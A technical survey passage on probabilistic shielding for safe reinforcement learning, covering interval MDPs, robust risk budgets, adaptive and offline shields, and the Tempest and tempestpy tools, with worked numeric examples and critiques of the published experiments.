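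Without the square root, η would be 0.018 for 100 trials, and an interval extending that far on each side of the observed frequency of heads would contain the true probability of a fair coin only about 24% of the time. At least one text version of the 2026 paper on adaptive shielding by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues omits the root. This is probably a slip in the text, since the paper follows the method by Galesloot and colleagues.

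### A game in which the opponent picks the probabilities

Intervals turn the model into an interval MDP, the most common kind of robust MDP. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, an adversary picks a distribution from the set for that state and action, and chance then draws the next state. The real environment is one possible adversary, provided its probabilities lie in the sets. Value iteration needs only one change, because the adversary now makes its choice after every action:

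V(*s*) = min over *a* of max over μ of Σ μ(*s′*) · V(*s′*)

where μ ranges over the distributions in the set for *s* and *a*.

The adversary has infinitely many options, but for intervals the worst one is easy to find. Start by giving every next state its lower probability, then hand out what is left to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose a vehicle takes a bend:

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst-case probability |
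| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crash | 1 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.08 |
| skid | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| clear road | 0 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.62 |

The lower ends add up to 0.72, which leaves 0.28. Of this, 0.06 goes to the crash, 0.20 to the skid, and the remaining 0.02 to the clear road. The risk of taking the bend is therefore 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The adversary may choose different probabilities on each visit to a state, so the guarantee also holds when probabilities change over time within their intervals. The adversary also chooses separately for each state and action, which can make the analysis too pessimistic. If the same wind affects a drone in two neighbouring cells, the adversary may still choose a gale in one and calm air in the other.

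### Transitions nobody has seen

The upper end of the interval stays above 0 even if no crash is ever recorded. After 368 safe detours, the probability that the vehicle's detour causes a crash could still be 0.01, so no shield based on these data alone can guarantee strict safety. If every action could have a crash probability of 0.01, the worst-case probability of a crash is 0.63 within 100 actions and 1 in an endless run.

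Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. therefore assume that the transition graph is known. Every transition outside the graph then has a probability of exactly 0, and data are needed only to estimate the other probabilities.

The other option is to assume a minimum probability *p*min for every transition that exists. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states that have occurred. If the sum exceeds 1 − *p*min, the remaining probability is less than *p*min, so there can be no other transition. When an action has always led to the same state, 368 trials are enough for *p*min = 0.01 and τ = 0.05. When it leads to two states equally often, the lower ends of both intervals fall below the estimated probabilities, and the rule needs about 38,000 trials.

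A direct count would need far fewer trials. At most 100 transitions with a probability of at least 0.01 can leave a state under a given action, and the probability that 757 trials miss any particular one is at most 0.0005. The probability that all of them appear is therefore at least 0.95. Both calculations need a value for *p*min, which is unknown for a road, though a programmer may know it for a video game.

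### A risk budget for uncertain probabilities

The shield by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tracks a risk budget, like its predecessor for known models. The agent again assigns a budget to each possible next state, but the average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set. If the agent randomizes between actions, the condition applies to the weighted average of the actions' worst cases.

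Suppose the other driver in the crossing game always pushes, and the data put the crash probability between 0.02 and 0.08. With a total budget of 0.10, the budget *b* left after a survived cut must satisfy 0.08 + 0.92*b* ≤ 0.10, so *b* is at most 0.0217. This is too small to allow a second cut with certainty, but the vehicle can cut again with probability 0.27. If the true crash probability is 0.05, the total risk is about 0.063, below the permitted 0.10. A shield that used the exact probability would have allowed two full cuts.

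The shield also needs a number β(*s*) for each state *s*, the smallest budget that the agent may assign to that state. At unsafe states β is 1. At every other state, at least one action must keep the worst-case average of β over its next states at or below β(*s*). Any β with this property is an upper bound on the robust value V, so a program may stop value iteration early if the iterates approach V from above. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that if β at the initial state is at most the risk limit *p*, every compliant policy meets the limit and the agent always has an allowed choice. The proof covers any temporal-logic requirement whose violations show up after finitely many steps.

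For an unknown MDP, the safety proof needs only one more premise, that the real probabilities lie in the learned sets. The proof that the shield costs little reward needs several:

- Some policy stays below the risk limit by a margin κ > 0 even under the worst probabilities in the sets.
- The history of the safety abstraction determines the full history.
- The total reward always lies between −*B* and *B*.
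- The MDP is finite, and all the models in the learned sets have the same graph.

Let η now be the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution in its learned set, and let *H* bound the average number of steps until the run has either failed or become permanently safe. If β is exact, the best compliant policy then earns at most

2*B* · η*H* / (κ + η*H*)

less than the best safe policy. The loss disappears as the sets shrink, but the bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With κ = 0.05, *H* = 10 and η = 0.01, it allows a loss of two thirds of 2*B*, and two rewards can never differ by more than 2*B* anyway. To bring the loss down to a tenth of 2*B*, η would have to be about 0.0006. Even 20,000 observed pushes leave an interval about 0.006 wide. (With discounted rewards, which count later steps less, a related bound needs neither *H* nor the condition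 on graphs.)

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also compare their approach with an earlier one that computes a permissive strategy for an interval MDP by gradually adding allowed actions. They consider the earlier approach sound but too restrictive. It lists the allowed actions for each state, so it can't allow a risky action once and forbid it the next time.

### Comparing four shields

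Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested their method on a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with two variants of each. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the overall confidence level was 0.95. They compared four shields, two of which use Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method for known models.

| Shield | Information it uses | Result |
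| --- | --- | --- |
| Known model | exact graph and probabilities | reference for safety and reward |
| Point estimates | observed frequencies, treated as exact | high reward, but often too unsafe with small or moderate samples |
| Robust, known graph | graph and intervals | met the safety requirement; reward rose with more samples |
| Robust, unknown graph | intervals and minimum probability | the same, but only after enough samples to establish the graph |

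In the slippery version of Pac-Man, no robust shield existed for small samples. The intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the risk limit in the worst case, so β at the initial state could not fall below *p*. An engineer would then have to collect more data or accept a higher risk. The shield with point estimates existed at every sample size, but this did not help where its guarantee was false.

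The evidence on safety is weaker than the results in the table suggest. Each evaluation measured how often the agent met the requirement over 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three random seeds. Fifteen safe episodes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 22% at τ = 0.05. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that point estimates fail, which the researchers observed directly, than that the robust shields are safe, which rests mainly on the proof.

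### Shields from a fixed dataset

With a simulator that can start in any state, engineers can choose which actions to test, but in offline reinforcement learning they have only a record of what an earlier policy did. Common methods improve on this baseline policy where data are plentiful and copy it elsewhere. One of them, SPIBB, copies the baseline's probability for every action that appears at most a chosen number of times in the dataset. This limits the loss of reward from bad estimates, but it makes the new policy only as safe as the old one.

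Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to these methods. They build an interval MDP from the dataset, mark some states as unsafe and some as targets, and compute the worst-case probability that the agent reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield blocks an action if this probability is at most 1 − θ even when the agent follows the best strategy after taking it. The shield also shifts probability in the baseline policy from forbidden actions to allowed ones. If the baseline chooses a forbidden action with probability 0.3 and two allowed actions remain, each gains 0.15. The new policy therefore never copies a forbidden action from the baseline, even when there is little data.

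Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset, every allowed action has a true success probability of at least 1 − θ if the agent acts safely afterwards. To keep the computation manageable, they ignore the risk already taken, so the guarantee limits only the risk per action. The proof also assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold. In practice some states have no such action, and the shield then allows the best available action and any others within a distance κ of it (a different κ from the margin above).

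In four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs per experiment, the shielded methods performed better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce. With large datasets, the two tended to perform equally well. In the largest benchmark, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average than the unshielded runs overall, for every size of dataset. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

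The experiments measure safety only indirectly. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so Galesloot and colleagues infer from a negative total that a policy sometimes enters one, but a positive total does not show that the policy always avoids them. The Pac-Man result is also probably due in large part to the known graph and the fallback. The threshold there was θ = 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, reaching that accuracy requires more than 18,000 observations of a single action, and the model has about 470,000 state-action pairs.

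### Why a cautious shield stays cautious

Without a simulator or an existing dataset, the agent has to collect the data itself, and the shield limits what it can collect. In the crossing game with no data, the crash probability after a push could be anything up to 1. A robust shield with a threshold of 0.05 therefore blocks "cut", just as it would block an action known to have a high risk. The vehicle then always takes the detour and learns nothing about cutting, so the shield blocks "cut" forever, even if a push never causes a crash.

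Bringing the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval below 0.05 would take 72 crash-free cuts. If each cut has a crash probability of 0.01, which is acceptable under this threshold, the probability of at least one crash in 72 cuts is just over a half. Somebody has to accept this risk before there is enough data for the shield to classify cutting as acceptable.

An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the interval instead and allows every action until the data show that it is too risky. This produces data quickly, but the data include accidents. With a threshold of 0.05 and τ = 0.05, a single crash on the first cut gives a lower end of 0.025, so the optimistic shield still allows cutting and blocks it only after at least two crashes.

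Brorholt and colleagues study this conflict in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a known graph and an environment that always starts from the same state, and they count accidents during data collection as real. Their method is a loop:

1. Estimate the probabilities from all the transitions observed so far, and compute a shield from the estimate.
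2. Let the agent learn behind this shield for a fixed number of episodes, by default 1,000, and record every transition.
3. Return to step 1 with the larger dataset.

At each step, the agent explores at random with probability 0.05. These random steps bypass the shield, which could otherwise block all new data. An episode of 100 steps contains five of them on average, and 99.4% of such episodes contain at least one. The shield therefore provides no guarantee during training, even if its model is perfect.

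Exploring through random steps is also slow. In the two-action crossing game, about one episode in 40 would include a cut by the vehicle, so 72 cuts would take roughly 2,900 episodes. If a better route starts with three forbidden moves in a row and each state has four actions, the agent makes all three by chance about once in 500,000 attempts.

When Brorholt and colleagues confined exploration to the allowed actions, the agent usually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference where that route was good enough, but in two of their five environments it kept the agent from finding more promising routes.

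### How much to trust the estimates

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the model. The first is the Hoeffding interval. The second is a point estimate that adds *w* − 1 imaginary observations of every possible next state, with *w* = 10 in their tests. The third, called linearly updating intervals, starts from a prior interval and gives it the weight of 5 to 10 imaginary observations by default. If the data fit the prior interval, the new upper end is the frequency obtained by adding ten imaginary observations to the data, with a frequency equal to the prior's upper end. The lower end is calculated in the same way. If the data contradict the prior interval, the method gives the prior less weight.

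The next table shows the results of these methods, and of the Clopper-Pearson interval, for a push that causes a crash in 5% of trials. The error level is 0.05 and the prior interval runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | 5 crashes in 100 pushes | 50 crashes in 1,000 pushes | Guarantee from finite data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.016 to 0.113 | 0.037 to 0.065 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.186 | 0.007 to 0.093 | yes |
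| Linearly updating intervals | 0.045 to 0.136 | 0.050 to 0.059 | no |
| Point estimate with *w* = 10 | 0.119 | 0.058 | no |

The width of a linearly updating interval shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the interval becomes too narrow. After 1,000 pushes with a true crash probability of 0.05, it contains the true value less than half the time. The interval still converges to the true value, but a "robust" shield built from it only uses the pessimistic end of an interval that may not contain the true value.

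The point estimate can also make the agent very cautious. With no data, the estimate gives a crash the same probability as every other possible outcome. In one environment, the agent using this estimator almost never left the area around its starting point.

### Results in five environments

The environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant had to get around a predator. In "sinkholes", the agent had to reach goals between holes. In "crossroads", the agent chose between a safe road and a more dangerous but more rewarding one, then followed the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it visited checkpoints near a gravity well.

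Brorholt and colleagues repeated each configuration 100 times. The table shows some of their results for the default shield, which uses the pessimistic end of linearly updating intervals and a threshold of 0.05. In each cell, the first number is the finished policy's reward and the second is its probability of an unsafe episode. The four horizon columns use an update every 1,000 episodes, and the last two use a horizon of 100 steps.

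| Environment | Horizon 6 | Horizon 75 | Horizon 100 | Horizon 200 | Update every 250 episodes | Update every 2,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 14.50 / 8.2% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | 6.42 / 3.1% | 4.39 / 4.4% | 5.27 / 4.4% | 5.33 / 3.1% | −10.74 / 9.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 48.50 / 3.3% | 56.35 / 3.7% | 57.05 / 3.7% | 57.18 / 3.6% | 78.71 / 5.4% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
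| Crossroads | 9.57 / 40.1% | 9.57 / 40.1% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | 24.61 / 47.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% | 8.27 / 4.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% | −2.32 / 0.0% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

A model checker computed the probabilities of unsafe episodes from the true model, so they don't depend on a small number of test runs.

The Crossroads results confirm that a short horizon is dangerous. With every tested horizon up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. At these longer horizons, the shield changed its decision about a single early choice that the agent could not reverse.

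In the aircraft environment, about 8% of episodes were unsafe even with a shield threshold of 5%. Looking further ahead could not help because episodes lasted only 20 steps. During training, the shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback, which allows actions almost as safe as the best available one even if their risk is above 5%. The threshold also limits the risk per action rather than per episode.

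Brorholt and colleagues add another explanation, which is that the agent first finds an imperfect route and visits it often, and this narrows the route's intervals. A safer route with little data has wide intervals and looks worse, so the pessimistic shield keeps the agent on the first one. Optimistic shields let the agent explore more states. Brorholt and colleagues conclude from this environment that robust estimates do not always lead to safer policies.

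More frequent updates did not always help either. In the aircraft environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. In gravity, the same change lowered the share from 8.2% to 0% but also lowered the reward. An early update can commit the agent to a route before it has seen much of the environment. Even at the default setting, rewards in three environments dropped after the first update because the set of allowed actions suddenly changed.

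The shield still helped where the unshielded agent behaved unsafely. In gravity, an unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for accidents. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%. The default adaptive shield reduced it to about 4%, but with less than half the reward. In most environments, about as many accidents occurred during training with the adaptive shield as with the shield computed from the true probabilities.

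Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter later, or directing random steps towards states with little data. With the first approach, the accidents happen early in training, which may be acceptable in a simulator but defeats the shield's purpose on a road.

### Environments that change

All these methods assume that the probabilities stay the same, so old data remain valid. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption for traffic lights. Its shield can override the controller at a junction. The shield incurs one penalty when the longest queues in the two directions differ in length and another each time it intervenes, and it minimises the long-run average of both. This improves performance but does not limit the probability of an accident.

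The shield has a known structure for each junction and estimates the probabilities of the next queue lengths and commands. After each observation, it multiplies the weight of every possible next state by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. The estimated probabilities are proportional to these weights, so old observations gradually lose influence. Every 500 seconds, the program computes a new shield and extends the model if queues have become longer than the model allowed.

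In simulations of one junction, traffic shifted towards a single direction, and in another test, a highway closure in Helsinki diverted cars onto smaller streets. The adaptive shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the controllers alone.

Forgetting old observations works much better for estimating traffic than for estimating the risk of rare accidents. In the long run, the past observations of an action together count for about 1/(1 − λ) observations, which is only 1.4 at λ = 0.3, the value in the main tests. Retaining the weight of the 368 crash-free trials that certify a risk of at most 0.01 would require a λ of at least 0.997, and the estimate would then take hundreds of observations to adjust to a change.

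Pranger and colleagues could recompute shields this often because they treated the controller's behaviour as random. An earlier method treated the controller as an opponent and solved a stochastic game. That method took 632 seconds with a queue limit of nine cars, compared with 0.16 seconds for the MDP, and exceeded the 900-second time limit with ten cars. The faster method relies on the controller continuing to behave as estimated.

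Tappler et al. also recompute shields as data arrive, but they learn the graph as well as the probabilities. Unless a minimum probability is known, learning the graph brings back the problem of transitions that exist but do not appear in the data.

### A learned estimate instead of a model

*ProSh* (2025) does not use a model. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest future cost the agent can still achieve after each action, and a shield uses these estimates to manage a budget. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average cost is within the budget. The budget limits the average total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor γ. It does not limit the probability of an accident.

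The proof depends on Δ, the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If the initial budget is large enough for the estimated safest action, the average cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, as much as the entire cost limit in four of the six tasks used to test *ProSh*. Measuring Δ would require knowing the true lowest cost, which the critic is supposed to estimate. Confidence intervals at least show the uncertainty about a rarely tried action, but a critic returns a number for every action, even one for which it has seen no data.

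In tests on simulated robots with three random seeds, *ProSh* kept the average cost below the limit throughout training in two speed tasks, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary. In the remaining two, where a robot had to reach a goal between hazards, the average stayed below the limit but the variation between runs extended above it. Only one of the five competing algorithms was safer on these two tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

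## What Tempest computes and what it leaves to the user

Working out a shield by hand is practical only for games about as small as the crossing game. Tempest, which a group at Graz University of Technology published in 2021, computes shields for larger games from a game and a property that the user supplies. It extends an existing model checker called Storm (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021, *TEMPEST*). Storm analyses Markov chains, which have chance but no choices, and MDPs (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Tempest adds algorithms for games with an opponent and turns the solution into a shield.

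### Describing the game

Tempest uses the modelling language of PRISM-games. A model in this language has variables, whose values together make up the state, and commands that change them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that each command consists of an action's name, a condition for when the action is available, and the possible changes with their probabilities. The crossing game looks like this:

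```
smg
player shield [detour], [cut], [stop] endplayer
player driver [yield], [push] endplayer

module crossing
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = h, 1 = e, 2 = goal, 3 = crash
  [detour] s=0 -> 1 : (s'=2);
  [cut]    s=0 -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [yield]  s=1 -> 0.01 : (s'=3) + 0.99 : (s'=0);
  [push]   s=1 -> 0.05 : (s'=3) + 0.95 : (s'=0);
  [stop]   s>1 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule

formula crash = (s=3);
```

The line for "push" means that if *s* is 1, it changes to 3 (the crash) with probability 0.05 and back to 0 with probability 0.95. The action "stop" does nothing, but the model needs it because every state must have at least one action.

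Tempest handles only turn-based games, so robots that move simultaneously in the real world have to take turns in the model. The modeller must choose the order carefully, because if the opponent moves first, the controller can react to a move that a real robot would not have seen yet, and the shield may allow unsafe actions. Letting the opponent move second is more cautious.

### Reading a property

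The user states the requirement in rPATL, a logic for describing what a group of players can achieve in a stochastic game. A formula lists the group in double angle brackets, followed by a query for a probability (P) or an expected reward (R). For example, `<<1,2>> Pmax=? [ F target ]` is a query for the highest probability with which players 1 and 2 can reach a target together. F means "eventually" and G means "always". All players outside the group work against it, so the game has only two sides however many players there are.

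For a shield, Tempest adds a prefix. One of the examples by Pranger and colleagues is:

`<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]`

It is easiest to read from the end:

- `G<=14 !crash` means that no crash happens in the next 14 steps.
- `<<shield>> Pmax=?` asks for the highest probability of this that the controller can achieve against the worst opponent. Tempest computes it separately for each action. The result is the action's safety value, which is one minus its risk.
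- `gamma=0.9` blocks every action with a safety value below 0.9.
- `PreSafety` requests a pre-shield. `PostSafety` would request a post-shield.

The shield therefore allows an action if its risk of a crash within 14 steps is at most 0.1. The paper's formal definition rules out the looser limit of 0.9 that a reader could take from its explanation of this example. In the crossing game, "detour" has a safety value of 1 and "cut" has 0.95, so the shield allows both. If a push caused a crash with probability 0.5, the shield would block "cut".

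The 14 steps include the opponent's moves. When two players alternate, the horizon covers only seven moves by each.

### Reading the output

Tempest writes a pre-shield as a table with one line per state. In an example by Pranger and colleagues with two robots and a threshold of 0.8, one line starts with the state's number and the values of its variables. These values apparently mean that the first robot is at position (1, 0), the second is at (3, 4), and the first moves next. The line ends with the allowed actions:

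`0.9:(0 {e}); 1:(2 {w})`

Each entry gives a safety value, then the action's number and initial. The robot may go east, with a safety value of 0.9, or west, with a safety value of 1. With a threshold of 0.95, only west would remain.

A post-shield's table instead pairs each action the agent might choose with the action the shield carries out. In the published example for the same state, the shield carries out west whether the agent chooses east or west. This shield evidently has a stricter threshold than the first one, since it replaces east, which has a safety value of 0.9.

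### Relative thresholds

Tempest also offers relative thresholds, where the shield blocks an action if its safety value is less than a factor λ times the best safety value in that state. The best action always passes this test, so every state has at least one allowed action.

The relative shields by Jansen and colleagues also use a factor λ, but they compare risks instead of safety values. This makes a large difference:

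| Situation | Jansen and colleagues, λ = 0.5 | Tempest, λ = 0.5 | Tempest, λ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cut" (risk 0.05) when "detour" has risk 0 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| swerving (risk 0.4) when braking has risk 0.3 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| an action with risk 0.5 when another has risk 0 | blocked | allowed | blocked |

An engineer who copies λ = 0.5 from one method to the other could get a shield that lets an agent take a 50% risk even when a perfectly safe action is available.

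### Optimal shields

The shields described so far limit the probability of an accident. Tempest can also compute optimal shields, which minimise a long-run average cost. In 2019, Avni and colleagues synthesised such shields for a traffic-light controller. The property for an optimal shield is `<Optimal> <<shield>> R{"r"}min=? [ S ]`, where *r* is the cost per step and S stands for the long-run average. Optimal shields are always post-shields.

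The cost usually combines poor performance with interference by the shield, as in the adaptive traffic-light shields by Pranger, Bloem and colleagues. For example, a traffic-light controller might favour one road, so that its queue is on average 6 cars longer than the other road's, and a shield that changes one command in ten might reduce the difference to 2. If each extra car costs 1 per step and each change costs *c*, the average cost is 6 without the shield and 2 + 0.1*c* with it, so the shield is worthwhile if *c* is below 40. The user controls how much the shield interferes by choosing *c*.

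A long-run average cost is a poor way to prevent accidents, because a single crash that costs 1,000 adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. For a crash to affect the average, the modeller has to assign a cost to every step after it.

To compute long-run averages, PRISM-games requires a controllable multi-chain game, in which one side can force play from any state into any of the regions where play can stay forever. The crossing game does not meet this condition because a vehicle that has reached the goal can no longer reach the crash. Pranger and colleagues say that Tempest has no such requirement and that they knew of no other tool without one.

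### The first experiments

Pranger and colleagues tested Tempest on a warehouse where a robot works among other robots. The smallest floor plan had 2 × 3 shelves and the largest 20 × 3, which gave games with 5,184 to 186,624 states. For each floor plan, they computed:

- A controller that repeatedly carries packages from an entrance to an exit by the shortest route.
- A safety shield against collisions, with a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of λ = 0.9.
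- An optimal shield that charges the robot for waiting at a blocked corridor and sends it on a detour when waiting becomes too expensive.

Computing a pre-shield took the same time as computing a post-shield. PRISM-games stopped with an error on the first task. It could compute safe controllers comparable to the safety shield, but Tempest was faster.

Tempest also computed the traffic-light shields of Avni and colleagues, and was orders of magnitude faster than the original implementation. The size of the game used to compute these shields depends on the largest number of waiting cars the model includes for each road.

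These experiments measured computing time, not how well the shields work with a learning agent. For a real warehouse, λ = 0.9 would be a lenient setting, because it lets the robot choose an action with a 10% risk of a collision within 14 steps even when a perfectly safe one is available.

### Certified error bounds for games

Until 2026, Tempest had algorithms with certified error bounds for MDPs but not for games. A shield for a game could therefore be based on a risk that value iteration had underestimated.

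Suppose the detour in the crossing game is closed and each cut causes a crash with probability 0.0000001. The vehicle has to keep cutting, so it will eventually crash with probability 1. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, and its first update raises this to 0.0000001. A program that stops once an update changes the estimates by less than 0.000001 would therefore stop after the first update and report almost no risk. A second sequence of estimates, starting at 1 and approaching the true value from above, would show that the first estimate is still useless, because the gap between the two would be almost 1.

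The missing bounds mattered only for properties without a time limit. With a horizon of 14 steps, value iteration gives the exact answer after 14 iterations, apart from rounding error, so the missing bounds did not affect the safety shields for the warehouse.

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer added algorithms that compute the probability of reaching unsafe states in games with certified error bounds. Their Python library, tempestpy, now uses such algorithms by default for both MDPs and games. Pranger and Könighofer do not report similar bounds for the long-run averages used for optimal shields.

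### Connecting the shield to a learning agent

Tempest was originally a command-line program written in C++, while most researchers in reinforcement learning use Python. They had to read Tempest's output table with their own code and connect it to the agent themselves. The library tempestpy does this for environments that use Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between learning agents and simulated worlds. The user goes through four steps:

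1. Give a "shield factory" the model and a property, such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 0.05.
3. Write a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model.
4. Put a wrapper around the environment that applies the shield at every step, either as a pre-shield or as a post-shield.

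The threshold is now the highest acceptable risk, whereas `gamma` was the lowest acceptable safety value, so a `gamma` of 0.95 corresponds to a threshold of 0.05. A user who enters 0.95 as the threshold will get a shield that allows actions with a 95% risk.

The translation function has to supply a value for every variable in the model. If the model divides a street into 5-metre cells and the agent observes that it is at 12.7 metres, the function must return cell 2, counting from 0. Some variables may be missing from the observation. In the hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's decisions depend on how long ago the valve last switched. If the agent observes only the water level, the function has to get this from another source.

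With a post-shield, the user also chooses the replacement action. Besides a fixed action or the safest one, Pranger and Könighofer suggest the safe action with the highest estimated reward. A fixed action is the simplest, but the user must make sure it is safe wherever the shield might use it. Braking, for example, may be the wrong response on ice or in front of a lorry.

Installation is still more work than for an ordinary Python library, because users must first build Tempest from source, as Pranger explains in *TempestPy*. The commands in *TempestPy* also differ slightly from those in the 2026 paper, so users may need to adapt the published example.

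### Grid worlds that come with a model

Writing the model is usually harder than connecting the shield. Pranger and Könighofer therefore provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that can generate their own models. It extends MiniGrid, a reinforcement learning library, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving figures. The user can give these figures tasks, such as going to a particular cell, moving at random or following the agent.

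One command writes the model in the PRISM language. If the world contains other figures, the model is a game in which they are opponents. Otherwise it is an MDP. The simulation and the model match by construction, so the user doesn't need to write a translation function.

In TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025), students use an earlier version of Tempest. They add lava to a grid world, then choose a threshold and a horizon below 30 steps. In one task, the shield must keep the agent out of the lava. In another, students must find settings that make the shield stop the agent from ever reaching its goal. A picture of the grid helps them see why this happens. It marks in yellow the states where the shield forbids some actions, and in orange those where it has to use its fallback.

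### Two training experiments

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two MiniGridSafe worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. It slipped north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. The shields used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, with no limit on the number of steps.

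In a simplified model, every slip takes the agent one tile closer to the lava, and a single move without a slip brings it to safety. An agent *k* slips away from the lava then has a risk of 0.1ᵏ, so a threshold of 0.01 keeps it at least two slips away, and a threshold of 0.001 at least three.

With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and broke the safety requirement only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

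In the second world, which had the patrolling figure, the shield's threshold was 0. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 when the patrol caught it, and lost 0.01 for every step. Unlike in the lava world, the unshielded agent's reward also stayed low.

The shielded agents started with a large advantage because their shields came from a complete and correct model of the world, while the unshielded agents had to learn the same facts from accidents. The experiments show how useful such a model can be, but they don't test whether users can build one when it isn't generated automatically.

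### What the threshold guarantees

Pranger and Könighofer write that a shield computed for a game "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". This holds for the risk of each action the shield allows under its threshold, but not for the risk of a whole run. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent may take a 1% risk again and again, so its total risk over a run can exceed 1%. A user can easily miss this, because the property `Pmin=? [ F "AgentLava" ]` refers to the probability of ever reaching the lava, which makes the threshold look like a limit on the risk per run.

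The fallback is a second exception, and an agent can need it without having broken a rule. In the simplified lava calculation, an agent two slips from the lava has a risk of 0.01, which the shield allows. If it slips once, its risk rises to 0.1 whatever it does. That is ten times the threshold, but the shield still has to allow the least dangerous action. The few accidents in the first experiment could therefore have happened even if the shield worked as designed.

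With a threshold of 0, as in the second experiment, the statement also holds for whole runs if the agent starts in a state where safety is possible.

A user who accepts some risk can still limit the risk over the whole run by adding a counter to the model. In the crossing game, the counter would record how often the vehicle has cut, and the model would classify a third cut as unsafe, like a crash. The third cut has a risk of 1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows only two cuts, and the vehicle crashes with probability at most 0.0975. This works because the count is now part of the state. However, the counter makes the model several times larger, and the translation function has to supply the count.

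### Other limits

Tempest computes shields from explicit-state models, storing every state separately, which restricts it to fairly small models. In a grid with 100 cells, each added robot multiplies the number of possible position combinations by 100, so two robots have 10,000 and four have 100 million. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use symbolic methods, which represent many states at once.

The shield must also observe the whole state. In 2021, Pranger and colleagues left partial information to future work, and the 2026 translation function still has to identify a single state. If a robot in fog can't tell which of two cells it is in, the user needs a different method, such as the one by Carr and colleagues.

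The user must also supply an accurate model, including every transition and probability that matters for safety. This is harder when the probabilities are estimated from data. The 2026 paper lists MDPs and stochastic games as the supported models, and neither it nor Pranger's installation guide mentions interval MDPs.

An engineer can often express intervals as a game instead, by adding a state after each of the controller's actions where the opponent chooses one of the extreme distributions that the intervals permit. At the bend in the previous section, the vehicle may crash, skid or reach a clear road. The four extreme distributions combine a crash probability of 0.02 or 0.08 with a skid probability of 0.10 or 0.30, and the remaining probability goes to the clear road. Every other permitted distribution is a mixture of these four, so the game gives the same worst-case risk of 0.14. However,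 the number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states.

*IntervalMDP.jl*, by Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, presents a program that avoids this growth by solving interval MDPs directly. They report that on an ordinary processor it was on average two to four times as fast as the best existing tools. The program can compute the risks for a shield, but the user would have to turn them into sets of allowed actions.

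### Other tools

Pranger and Könighofer write that, to their knowledge, Tempest is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. At least two other tools come close enough that this claim needs qualification.

The Python library MASA has a module, *Probabilistic Shielding*, that implements the risk budgets by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and also works with Gymnasium. Unlike a threshold in Tempest, it limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Like Tempest, it needs a model. The tutorial *Probabilistic Shielding MiniPacman* uses a small version of Pac-Man because the program can read the game's transition probabilities directly.

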